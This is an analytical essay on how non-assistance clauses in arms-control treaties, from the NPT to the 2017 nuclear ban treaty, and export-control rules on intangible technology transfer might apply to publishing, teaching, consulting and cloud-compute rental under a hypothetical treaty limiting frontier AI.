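# Intangible technology transfer and the scope of non-assistance duties for AI research

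## What a non-assistance duty is, and why AI research tests it

A non-assistance duty is a state's treaty obligation not to help others do what the treaty forbids. Treaties that ban weapons usually include one. For instance, a state that gives up chemical weapons also promises not to help anyone else make them. The best-known example is in Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons.

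Help can be a physical shipment, such as a centrifuge or a drum of uranium, or knowledge alone, such as an emailed design, a course of lectures, or a phone call in which an expert explains what went wrong. Intangible technology transfer means passing on controlled technology by electronic transmission, speech, teaching or the movement of people, without shipping an object.

Much of what researchers know about artificial intelligence spreads through intangible transfer. A treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems would probably need a non-assistance duty, and its drafters could borrow the NPT's wording. That wording might forbid little more than deliberate aid to a violator, or it might also cover ordinary scientific activity, including papers, students, consultants and rented computers.

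### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

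Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Those states also undertake "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or otherwise acquire the weapons. Article II prohibits the treaty's other parties from receiving or making nuclear weapons, and from seeking or receiving "any assistance in the manufacture" of them.

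The ban on transferring nuclear weapons therefore covers every recipient, while the ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons. The negotiators intended this to let the United States keep helping Britain design and build warheads, according to the history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980). Mohamed Shaker took part in the negotiations as an Egyptian diplomat.

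A ban only on handing over finished weapons would have left open a more likely route to the bomb, which was help in building one. In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to give China nuclear technology and sample materials. Moscow cancelled the agreement in June 1959 without having delivered a finished weapon, but Shaker links the Soviet aid to the device that China exploded in October 1964.

Ireland began pressing for a rule against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. Frank Aiken, its Minister for External Affairs, argued that the nuclear powers had to promise first not to supply the weapons to other states, because otherwise those states would fear that a rival might receive one and would try to build their own. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative, objected that nobody could verify such a promise. Aiken answered that keeping it would so clearly serve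 every nation that complete physical control might be unnecessary. Lodge's objection is stronger against a ban on passing information, because a transfer of information leaves less evidence than a transfer of a warhead.

The Irish drafts first covered information in 1960, when they called on the nuclear powers not to share what a state would need to know to make nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted that text by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions, including the United States. Shaker, drawing on William Bader's study of American policy, attributes the US abstention largely to the Eisenhower administration's opposition to any limit on sharing nuclear technology with allies.

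A year later the UN General Assembly (1961) unanimously adopted what diplomats came to call the Irish Resolution, which supplied the guiding idea of the NPT. It called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would refrain "from transmitting the information necessary for their manufacture". The draft Ireland circulated on 17 November lacked those words. According to Ronan (1961), in *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin (Dublin)*, a confidential account by a member of the Irish delegation, the delegation added them on 29 November simply because the previous year's resolution had contained the idea and it seemed best to keep it.

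One of the earliest forms of the duty, then, banned an intangible transfer, but only of information *necessary* to make the weapon. The NPT's drafters replaced this ban with the three verbs, dropping both the word "information" and the limit on it. Shaker traces two of the verbs, "encourage" and "induce", to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article I does not distinguish information that a bomb-maker must have from information that only saves him time, and most published science is of the second sort.

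States without nuclear weapons wanted compensation for giving up something that the five kept. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all of them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for that purpose. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The parties must therefore help each other with nuclear science while withholding help with nuclear weapons, although much of the science is the same. Under Article III, a supplier may deliver fissile material and specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under international safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs. Article III sets no such condition on knowledge. Whether a lecture on reactor physics falls under Article IV or Article I depends on what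 it helps the audience to do.

In September 1967 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed two changes to the draft treaty. The first would have explicitly banned non-nuclear-weapon states from helping countries outside the treaty acquire nuclear weapons, which the draft did not expressly do. The second would have required each nuclear-weapon state to ensure that no company or private person under its jurisdiction took part in forbidden acts. The two superpowers refused both changes. They said that help from a non-nuclear party would already count as a violation. The American delegate said that United States law kept the government in control of nuclear-weapons work, so the promises that mattered were those of governments, not companies.

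Shaker called the surviving gap between non-nuclear states dangerous. He had served on the delegation that lost the argument, but he could also cite the legal scholar Mason Willrich, who found the superpowers' reluctance hard to justify. The American answer about companies fits AI badly. Private firms train most of the leading models, and no government controls that work the way Washington controlled warhead design. A state would have to keep its promise largely by regulating people who do not work for it.

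### How the wording spread

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for everyone, with no privileged class of states, so its duty not to help binds every party. Its drafters still thought of the recipient as a public body. Casey-Maslen (2018), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, notes that the convention covered only help to states and international organisations. The summary in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* uses "anyone" for the recipient, which is wider than the treaty itself.

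The Chemical Weapons Convention extended the non-assistance duty to cover help given to "anyone", including companies and individuals. Under its general obligations, which appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, each party undertakes never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids its parties to do. The convention also covers more kinds of help than the NPT, which bars help towards getting the weapon. It bars help with any forbidden activity, so aid to someone who already holds a stockpile and wants to use it is a breach too.

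Negotiators have reused the formula ever since. The 1997 landmine treaty, in the text reproduced by UNMAS (the United Nations Mine Action Service), repeats it word for word. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons follows it closely. *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, a guide from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with that treaty, quotes the clause in full. The negotiators of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions left out "in any way" because some NATO members wanted to remain free to plan operations jointly with the United States.

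| Treaty | Who owes the duty | Whom they may not help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Nuclear-weapon states | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, or gaining control over them |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Every party | States and international organisations | Making or acquiring biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Every party | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids |
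| Landmine treaty (1997) | Every party | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Every party | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids, without the words "in any way" |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Every party | Anyone | Any activity the treaty forbids |

Commentators on the 2017 treaty assume that sharing knowledge can count as assistance. Casey-Maslen gives technological know-how as an example of forbidden assistance, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor includes expert information and the secondment of nuclear scientists to another state's weapons programme. Casey-Maslen worked for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a leading supporter of the treaty, so we would expect him to read the prohibition broadly. Some governments were less certain what it covered. During the negotiations the Netherlands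 asked for definitions of "assist", "encourage" and "induce", and Singapore complained that the provision was "not clear", although the same verbs had been in force in the NPT for nearly half a century.

### What goes into a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most generally capable AI models. It is a very large file of numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step until the model performs well on its training examples. Developers need four things to produce one.

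Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Data are the examples from which the model learns, which are text, computer code, images and, increasingly, records of tasks done well or badly. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network, the procedure for adjusting the numbers inside it, and the techniques that keep a long run stable or get the same result from less compute. Skilled people combine the other three. They know which published methods still work at large scale and recognise the early signs of a failing run. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and which documents do not fully convey.

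Algorithms and skill can cross a border without a shipment. An algorithm may fit into a few pages, and once its inventors post it online, readers in every country can have it the same day. Skilled people can travel abroad or share what they know over a video call. Data can also travel by cable, but developers gather much of theirs from the open web and need no foreign helper for that part. Chips are costly physical objects that customs officers can count, but their owner can sell a foreign customer the use of them without moving them.

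Governments already try to control some of these flows through export-control regimes, national laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology may go abroad. Groups of states agree on many of these lists, notably the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear items and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). An exporter can check whether an item is listed, but a state bound "not in any way to assist" has no comparable list and must judge each kind of help by its connection with the forbidden result.

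### The illustrative clause and four ordinary activities

Testing the NPT's words on AI requires a fixed wording. Suppose that a treaty contained this one:

"Each Party undertakes not in any way to assist, encourage or induce any other State or person to develop prohibited AI."

The clause is a tool for analysis, and no treaty in force contains it. "Prohibited AI" means whatever AI development the imagined treaty bans, such as training above a set amount of computation. The verbs and the phrase "not in any way" come from the NPT. As in the later treaties, every party owes the duty, which covers help given to private persons as well as states. But the clause follows the older, narrower model in covering only help with developing prohibited AI, not help with using it.

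Much then depends on what counts as developing. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden in the NPT talks, raised the same difficulty over the word "manufacture". She compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung it would be reasonable to block. She wanted a rung in the middle, because banning only the final act would come late, and probing scientists' laboratory research would be difficult and, most governments would feel, an undesirable intrusion.

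A limit on training compute applies when a developer starts a very large run and leaves research below that threshold free. The non-assistance duty could remove part of that freedom. Help with permitted research may still help somebody carry out a prohibited run, and the phrase "in any way" sets no obvious limit on how indirect that help can be. Four everyday activities of AI researchers and companies raise this problem in different forms.

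The first is publishing. A university team posts a paper, written for no particular reader, on a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation. A company abroad that is planning a prohibited training run reads the paper and uses the method, which halves its computing bill.

Training people can also transfer knowledge. For example, a foreign doctoral student might spend two years in a frontier laboratory working on a permitted project. She breaks no rule and takes no documents home, but she returns with judgement gained from watching large training runs succeed and fail. She then joins a national AI programme whose plans nobody at the laboratory knows.

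In consulting, the audience is a single client. An engineer might join several calls with a foreign developer whose training run keeps collapsing, look at the logs, and explain which settings to change. Unlike the university team, he knows whom he is helping and what the run is for, and he could find out how large it is.

In the last case, a cloud company rents several thousand chips to a foreign developer for three months. The chips stay in the company's data centre, and the customer sends instructions over the internet and downloads the finished model. The company teaches its customer nothing about AI, but it supplies compute, which the imagined treaty would use to measure a breach.

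## What "assist, encourage or induce" means in law

A paper, a doctoral place, a consulting call or a cloud contract would breach the illustrative clause only if it counted as assisting, encouraging or inducing. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does not define these verbs, and general international law has no clear definition of them either. Lawyers therefore rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, the purpose of the treaty, the negotiating records, and governments' declarations about the same words in other treaties.

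*The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies this method to the 2017 treaty. The ICRC promotes respect for the laws of war, but its opinion does not bind states, and it wrote the note partly to reassure governments that the clause poses no major technical obstacle to joining. The note is still relevant to the NPT's wording because both treaties use the same verbs and the phrase "in any way".

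### Three verbs, and help that comes to nothing

To assist an act is to help, aid or support it, which makes it easier to carry out. A state that sends a foreign weapons programme money, a machine tool or an engineer assists it. Encouraging or inducing an act makes it more attractive to whoever is considering it. The ICRC adopts dictionary definitions of both words, under which encouraging means persuading someone by giving support and advice, and inducing means succeeding in persuading or leading them.

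The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor distinguishes "encourage" from "induce" differently than the ICRC does. It defines inducing as offering something in exchange for the act, so every inducement is also an encouragement. If a government promises its neighbour a trade deal for building a bomb and the neighbour refuses, the Monitor could call the offer an inducement, while under the ICRC's dictionary sense it would be only encouragement. The label makes little difference because the treaty forbids both and the consequences are identical.

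Encouragement needs no transfer of goods or knowledge. Casey-Maslen applies the word to NATO's 2010 strategic concept, a policy document that commits the alliance to keeping a mix of nuclear and conventional forces. In his view, an ally that joined the 2017 treaty would have to disavow that support for nuclear weapons. In the AI case, a minister who publicly urged another government to start a prohibited training run would be encouraging it, even if no researcher in the minister's country helped. Publishing, teaching, consulting and renting out chips mostly raise the question of assistance, which is also the subject of most state practice and legal writing.

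The ICRC holds that a state can breach the clause even if the banned act never takes place, because the ban on helping is a separate obligation from the bans on making or using the weapon. On this reading, a state that trains engineers for a neighbour's warhead programme would breach the clause even if the neighbour later cancelled the programme.

The Monitor adds that the banned activity must be under way or close at hand, not merely a theoretical possibility. For AI, the two positions together would mean that a government could breach the clause by helping a developer prepare a prohibited run that never took place, but probably not by helping a laboratory that might one day consider such a run.

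### Whom the NPT lets a state help

The NPT does not ban every kind of help with nuclear weapons. Shaker sorts the possible helpers and recipients into four pairs, and the treaty clearly forbids both giving and receiving help in only one of them, when a nuclear-weapon state helps a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The NPT's final text is narrower than an earlier American version, which also banned help with preparations for manufacture and with testing. The final text dropped both, and Shaker concludes that a non-nuclear-weapon state could accept help with activities that do not amount to manufacture or involve it. But almost any nuclear assistance could be useful to a weapons programme. Under the NPT, safeguards on peaceful supplies help to show what they are for. Shaker also records a fear that nuclear-weapon states would cite their duty not to assist as a reason to deny individual countries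 commercially valuable technology. Under an AI treaty without an equivalent of safeguards, governments would have to judge the purpose of assistance largely on suspicion.

India objected that the treaty left nuclear-weapon states free to help one another, which could let a less advanced nuclear power catch up. Japan said more mildly that the lack of a ban on such help did not amount to permission, and that self-restraint would fit the spirit of the treaty.

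The 1963 test-ban treaty did limit some of this help. Its parties promised to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" nuclear tests in the prohibited environments. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that this would restrict the transfer of materials and information to a country that carried out such tests or planned to. He therefore read even "participating", a narrower word than "assisting", to cover sharing information.

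Non-nuclear-weapon states may also help nuclear-weapon states, for example by selling them uranium for warheads. The first American draft, of August 1965, would generally have barred non-nuclear-weapon states from giving assistance, but the final text omits this ban. Canada sold uranium only for peaceful purposes and under safeguards, and Latin American states accepted a wider prohibition in their regional treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

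It is disputed whether the NPT bars a non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another that has not joined the treaty. When the superpowers refused Egypt's amendment on this point, the Americans argued that a state giving such help would be presumed to want the bomb for itself. Elizabeth Young, a British writer on arms control, found this a little unworldly, since a government determined to acquire weapons could hire foreign help and leave the treaty at the last moment. She also noted an American delegate's concession that the treaty permitted whatever it did not specifically prohibit, a principle that makes it harder to read vague verbs such as "assist" broadly.

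The illustrative clause closes these gaps because it binds every party and covers every recipient. If negotiators gave some states a right to build AI that others had to forgo, the problem of the states with that right helping one another would return.

The NPT's history does little to settle the meaning of "assist". In 1975 the parties declared that all of them had faithfully observed Articles I and II, and according to Shaker the UN Secretariat had received no complaint of a breach by August 1979. Governments therefore did not have to argue in a formal dispute during those years over where assistance begins.

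### The ICRC's test

The ICRC's analysis comes down to four questions, and a state breaches the duty only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Is the conduct of a kind that can help, encourage or induce?
2. Does it have a causal link to an act that the treaty prohibits?
3. Does it contribute significantly to that act, or make the act significantly more attractive?
4. Did the state intend this result, or know that it would follow in the ordinary course of events?

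Almost any kind of conduct can count as assistance. The ICRC takes "in any way" to cover omissions as well as actions. During the 2017 negotiations, several governments, including Austria, Mexico and South Africa, thought the treaty needed no separate ban on financing or transit because the ban on assistance already covered them. A standard commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the ICRC quotes, counts intellectual support, specialised personnel and "technological-scientific know-how" as possible assistance. The fact that a state had shipped nothing would therefore not be a defence.

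In 2016 the United States warned its NATO allies that a country joining the future nuclear weapons ban might believe it was legally required to block all of the alliance's nuclear cooperation. Casey-Maslen calls that view plainly wrong, because permitting something does not count as assisting or encouraging it. Each party is responsible for its own conduct and has no duty to impose disarmament on others. Likewise, a party to an AI treaty would not have to stop a prohibited training run in another country merely because it could.

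The help must be linked to a prohibited act. It is not enough that the recipient also commits such acts. A state may take part in a military exercise with a nuclear-armed ally if the cooperation involves no nuclear weapons. The ICRC likewise accepts Switzerland's view that states may cooperate on protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, even with countries outside the treaty.

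A significant contribution need not be direct or essential, so a state cannot excuse itself by showing that the recipient would have managed without the state's help. Remote or minimal contributions do not count. The ICRC gives no measure for the wide range between "minimal" and "essential", and leaves it to judgement in each case.

The ICRC acknowledges that the negotiators of the 2017 treaty did not expressly discuss a causal threshold. It infers one from declarations that states made when joining the landmine treaty and from the general law of state responsibility. Some threshold seems necessary, since without one even selling food to a weapons scientist would count as assistance, but no negotiating text sets it at "significant".

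The **mental element** is what the helper must know or intend before the help counts as a breach. Nobody disputes that a state breaches the duty if it intends to help. According to the ICRC, a state also breaches it if it only knows that its conduct would assist a prohibited activity in the ordinary course of events. A court or another government could infer this knowledge from the facts. The inference is easy if a state sends enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme, although the supplier may still show that circumstances prevented it from knowing.

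The ICRC's note is loose about what a state must know. It first frames the test as whether the state knew that its conduct *would* assist, but then requires reasonable certainty only that the conduct was *capable* of contributing significantly. The difference hardly matters for enriched uranium, but it is large for general scientific knowledge, because a government may be quite sure that a method is capable of helping a banned project and have no idea whether anyone will use it for one. "Would" fits the ICRC's own conclusion better and is the more sensible standard for dual-use research.

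### The evidence for "knowledge is enough"

The best evidence from the negotiations is Sweden's June 2017 proposal to insert "intentionally" before "assist, encourage or induce". Other states did not accept the change, and the conference adopted the clause without it. The ICRC takes this to indicate that most states did not want to limit the ban to deliberate help.

That inference is reasonable but not strong. Delegations can reject an amendment because they think it redundant, or because they do not want to reopen a settled text days before the end. Other statements support the ICRC's inference, though. South Africa said that any state that "knowingly" financed prohibited activities would contravene the treaty. Austria, arguing that a ban on transit was unnecessary, asked what assistance was if not knowingly allowing transit.

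The ICRC also relies on Article 16 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. These articles set out general rules on when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state in a wrongful act is responsible if it acts with "knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it.

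The article's wording favours a knowledge standard, but according to the commission's commentary, the helper must give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, and the relevant organ of the state must have intended to facilitate it. The ICRC reports that most authorities treat knowledge as the minimum, and Casey-Maslen applies the same standard to the supply of weapon components and know-how.

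Article 16 is only an analogy for a treaty clause. It applies only once the assisted state has committed the wrongful act, whereas the ICRC finds that a party can breach the treaty duty without one. It also requires the recipient to be breaking its own obligations. Casey-Maslen notes that a recipient outside the 2017 treaty may be breaking no rule, yet a party is still forbidden to help it. Article 16 also refers only to help given to "another State", so lawyers have had to ask separately whether it extends to armed groups. An analysis in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, rated the legal risk of aiding such groups as high. The illustrative clause avoids that problem by naming "any other State or person".

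Under the commission's general rules, a breach of international law requires neither fault nor intention unless the particular obligation does. The illustrative clause has no word like "knowingly". "Encourage" and "induce" suggest an aim, but a state can assist by accident, so on a purely literal reading a government could breach the clause through help it never knew it was giving. Neither the ICRC nor Casey-Maslen goes that far, and such a rule would make governments answerable for every unsuspected use of their scientists' work. Drafters who wanted to exclude it would do better to say so in the clause than to rely on commentators.

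### Narrower views

When Australia joined the landmine treaty in 1999, it declared that it would interpret "assist" to mean "actual and direct physical participation" in a prohibited activity. Indirect support, such as guarding the personnel of a non-party state while they did so, would remain lawful. Zimbabwe said in 2002 that the term should not be defined too broadly.

Britain took the opposite view of the same treaty. Its list of unacceptable assistance included training others to use mines, agreeing to operational plans that allowed their use, and providing security or transport for them. Brazil wanted the broadest possible interpretation, and the ICRC reports that most parties favoured a broad one. The text also supports a broad interpretation, because "in any way" is hard to reconcile with a limit to direct, physical involvement.

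Australia's formula would exclude nearly everything of interest from the illustrative clause. The clause would not cover an expert who explained to a foreign team how to rescue a failing training run, because the expert would not have physically participated in anything. Rusk's view of the test-ban treaty, Britain's inclusion of training and the chemical-weapons commentary's inclusion of know-how all count against that result.

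Austria's later position is a more serious alternative to the ICRC's. In May 2018 Thomas Hajnoczi, head of the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament department, wrote in an email that the three verbs refer to measures that states take "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" prohibited activities. In his view, merely belonging to an alliance with nuclear-armed states, or taking part in manoeuvres with them, would not be a breach. The email was written after the conference had ended, and it is hard to reconcile with Austria's suggestion during the negotiations that knowledge was enough. But it came from a state that had helped write the clause, and it directly addresses the mental element, which Australia's declaration does not.

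The NPT's history also gives some support to a test of purpose. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told senators that facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation of Article II. He said that building a prototype bomb, or components with no other use, would be a violation. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not in itself be one. Foster was discussing manufacture, not assistance, so the parallel is loose. Still, it would be odd if a state could lawfully enrich uranium for peaceful ends but another state breached the treaty by helping it.

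Another group of statements often narrows the meaning of assistance less than it seems to. Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Norway and Britain declared, with regard to the landmine treaty, that "mere participation" in operations with the forces of non-party states was not "by itself" assistance. They wanted to keep fighting beside the United States, which had not joined the treaty. Their declarations limit which conduct counts as linked to the banned act, but leave open what a state must know or intend once that link exists. Britain made its declaration while holding a broad view of assistance. The ICRC can accommodate these declarations without changing its test.

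These materials support two readings of the illustrative clause. On the **broad reading**, a knowing and significant contribution to the development of prohibited AI breaches the clause. On the **narrow reading**, the helper must actively and intentionally support that development. The narrow reading follows Austria and omits Australia's requirement of physical participation, so passing on knowledge through teaching or advice can breach the clause on either reading.

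The two readings agree about a government that sends its best engineers to make a prohibited run succeed, and about one whose contribution is trivial or unwitting. They differ on a case common in commerce and science, where the helper knows what the recipient is doing and helps substantially in the course of ordinary business, but does not care how it turns out.

The words "in any way" and what happened to Sweden's amendment favor the broad reading, but that reading covers a lot of conduct. The Monitor applied a version of it to the 2017 treaty and found that 40 states assisted, encouraged or induced prohibited activities in 2024. Only Kazakhstan was a party to the treaty and so in breach. The other 39 had not joined, and they included all 34 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. If negotiators of an AI treaty expected a similar result for their own cloud companies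 and universities, some would refuse to sign, and others would sign but declare that they read the clause narrowly.

### Whose conduct counts

The clause binds states, but companies, universities and individuals do most AI research. Under international law, the conduct of a state's organs counts as conduct of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, police and local authorities, whatever the rank of the official. The rule would normally cover a researcher in a government laboratory when she acts in her official capacity. It would also cover a minister who approved a foreign training programme, or a licensing officer who authorised a company's export. In the licensing case, the state's act is the authorisation rather than the export.

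The conduct of private persons is not in itself conduct of the state, but it becomes so if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that heavy American funding and support for the contra rebels did not make all of the rebels' acts attributable to the United States. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations. It was still responsible for its own support of the rebels.

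The same distinction would matter for public research money. A government grant to a university team would not make the team's paper an act of the government. But the grant itself is the government's own conduct, and it could be assistance if the government knew the work it was funding would contribute to a prohibited run. International law also treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its control to bring about a particular result.

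A state may also be responsible for failing to stop private persons if it has a duty to stop them. When demonstrators seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran became responsible partly because its authorities failed in their duty to take steps to protect the embassy. It is unclear whether a bare promise "not to assist" includes a comparable duty to restrain private helpers.

Egypt tried to close this gap in the NPT talks with its proposal on companies and private persons. It argued that the good faith of governments was not enough, since independent firms played a large part in the arms business, and that the treaty should not depend on differences between national legal systems. Nigeria offered a similar text that would have bound every party. The Soviet delegate answered that Articles I and II already covered all possible recipients, including private persons, but this did not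 address Egypt's concern about private parties that provide assistance.

Shaker nevertheless concludes that a violation by persons under a state's jurisdiction would make that state responsible, and the Monitor says much the same of companies that build key components of nuclear weapons. That claim is too broad under the rules on attribution, but it is sound where the treaty also obliges the state to control such people. Article 5 of the 2017 treaty requires each party to take all appropriate measures, including criminal penalties, to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by persons, or on territory, under its jurisdiction or control. A party that let a company build warhead components would therefore breach Article 5, whether or not it also breached the ban on assistance.

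The illustrative clause has no such companion provision. If a private cloud company rented chips to a prohibited project without any official involvement, the company's government could argue that it had not assisted anyone. Its opponents would reply that the ICRC considers omissions a form of assistance, and that a state that learned of the contract and did nothing was not carrying out the treaty in good faith. The government has the stronger argument until it learns of the contract, after which its argument weakens. A treaty meant to cover private AI developers would need to expressly require states to legislate.

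The UN Security Council can also impose a non-assistance duty without a new treaty. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it decided that all states shall refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casey-Maslen notes that the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member. The provision covers help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, but not to national weapons programmes. It does not apply to AI as such, but it shows that states can owe such a duty to all others at once, including those that never negotiated its terms.

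### Selling electricity to a weapons plant

An example from outside AI separates the two readings more clearly. Suppose a treaty contains the illustrative clause with "make nuclear weapons" in place of "develop prohibited AI". One party's state power company sells electricity to a neighbouring state that has not joined the treaty and builds warheads. The party directs the sales, so they are clearly attributable to it.

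In the simplest case, the company sells bulk power to the neighbour's national grid, and a small part of it reaches the warhead plant. Even if the government knows this, the sale is lawful on either reading because its contribution to any warhead is minimal.

Now suppose the company builds a dedicated line to the plant and charges its normal industrial price. The plant cannot run without power, and the government knows what it produces. On the broad reading, this is probably a breach. The contribution need not be essential, so the government could not defend the sale by saying that the plant could have bought its own generators, unless doing so would have been so easy that the line hardly mattered. On the narrow reading, the sale is lawful if the company was selling electricity as it would to a steelworks, but unlawful if the government approved the line in order to keep the plant working.

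| Sale of electricity | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk power to a grid that also feeds the plant | Lawful: contribution too small | Lawful |
| Dedicated line at the normal price, use known | Probable breach | Lawful, unless the aim is to support the plant |
| Dedicated line, state reasonably believes that the plant makes aluminium | Lawful until it learns the truth | Lawful |
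| Cut-price power so that the plant can finish its warheads | Breach | Breach |

The ICRC's test has no exception for ordinary goods, so electricity is not outside the clause merely because every factory needs it. A warhead plant needs power as much as it needs specialised tools, so the size of the contribution does not separate the two. They differ in what the seller can be expected to know. A seller can infer the purpose of a part that fits only a warhead from the order itself, but can infer almost nothing from an order for electricity. This lack of knowledge protects the electricity seller, but on the broad reading the protection ends once the seller learns the purpose in some other way.

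If the power company were private, the government would not have made the sale. The clause would still cover the government's conduct if it directed the company to build the line, or if it approved the connection knowing what the plant made. If it did not intervene in the contract, the result would depend on whether the clause covers omissions, which is unsettled, or on whether the treaty separately required it to legislate.

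## Technical data, technical assistance and know-how

Export-control officials often know little about what a foreign recipient intends to do with transferred knowledge, so they work mainly from lists. They first ask whether the knowledge relates to a listed item, and in most cases only then consider who wants it and why.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes two sets of guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulates for it. The first covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The second covers dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to fuel-cycle work outside international safeguards. The second set, reproduced in the agency's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), defines technology as "specific information" required for the "development",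 "production" or "use" of a listed item. Development includes every phase before production, from design research to prototypes. Use includes operation, installation, maintenance and repair.

The information can take two forms. **Technical data** is recorded technology, such as blueprints, formulae, models, manuals and instructions. **Technical assistance** is provided by people, and the guidelines give instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services as examples. Assistance may include a transfer of data, so a consultant who explains a process and leaves the manual with the client has supplied both.

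The Wassenaar Arrangement uses nearly the same definitions, according to *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 2001 the Arrangement's members agreed that national law should permit controls on listed software and technology however the transfer takes place. An emailed design therefore has the same status as a posted one, and so does a phone call in which an engineer reads out the important numbers.

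### The "required" test

Without limits, these definitions would cover much ordinary engineering. During the cold war, Western states coordinated their embargo on the Eastern bloc through a committee called COCOM. In the 1970s its members agreed to control technical data and assistance for the development, production and use of all listed items, so far as national law allowed. European governments and companies often complained about the cost and doubted that the controls worked. In the early 1990s the members narrowed the rule to technology "required" for a listed item. Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two other regimes later built their own technology controls on that structure.

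The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines "required" technology as only the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions that put an item on the list. One entry covers machines that lay composite tape for airframes or missiles and coordinate their movements in five or more axes. A method for coordinating the fifth axis is required technology, but a textbook on electric motors is not, even though building the machine depends on the knowledge in it.

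Required technology stays controlled even when it also applies to an unlisted product. A company that used the five-axis method to make boat hulls would still need a licence to send the method abroad. But the controls do not cover the minimum technology a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export the government has approved. They also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

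The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines connect technology to the list more loosely. They subject technology "directly associated" with a listed item to as much scrutiny as the item itself, again as far as national law permits. They do not separately define "required", so officials have more room to decide how close the association must be.

### Catch-all controls

A buyer can avoid an export control list by ordering an item just below its thresholds. A catch-all control closes part of this gap by requiring a licence for unlisted items when their intended use or user is of concern.

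The two regimes differ considerably in how far they control unlisted items. Under the nuclear guidelines, states should require authorisation for any unlisted item, whatever its destination, that is or may be intended even in part for a "nuclear explosive activity". That phrase includes research on a nuclear explosive device as well as its design, manufacture and testing. It does not include unsafeguarded enrichment or reprocessing as such, which is instead a reason to refuse listed items.

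The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) advise exporters to make sure that unlisted dual-use items bound for a country under a binding United Nations arms embargo, or a relevant regional one, are not intended for a "military end-use". This catch-all does not cover unlisted items for the army of a country under no such embargo, though states may go further in their own laws.

In *Examining intangible controls*, a King's College London report, Stewart (2016) writes that some governments also apply the catch-all to technical assistance. Advisers then need a licence if they know, or the government has told them, that their client is working on weapons of mass destruction. Stewart found that governments tend not to use these powers often, but he considered them a helpful deterrent and a fallback when intelligence reveals a contract's true purpose.

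The catch-all is the export control tool most like the illustrative clause, because both depend on what the recipient is doing. Under the nuclear guidelines, the relevant intention is the purpose of the transfer, so a helper need not share the recipient's aims. This is closer to the broad reading of the clause than to the narrow one. The catch-all has a milder consequence, however, because it requires the exporter to ask for permission, which the government may grant, while the clause forbids the government to assist at all.

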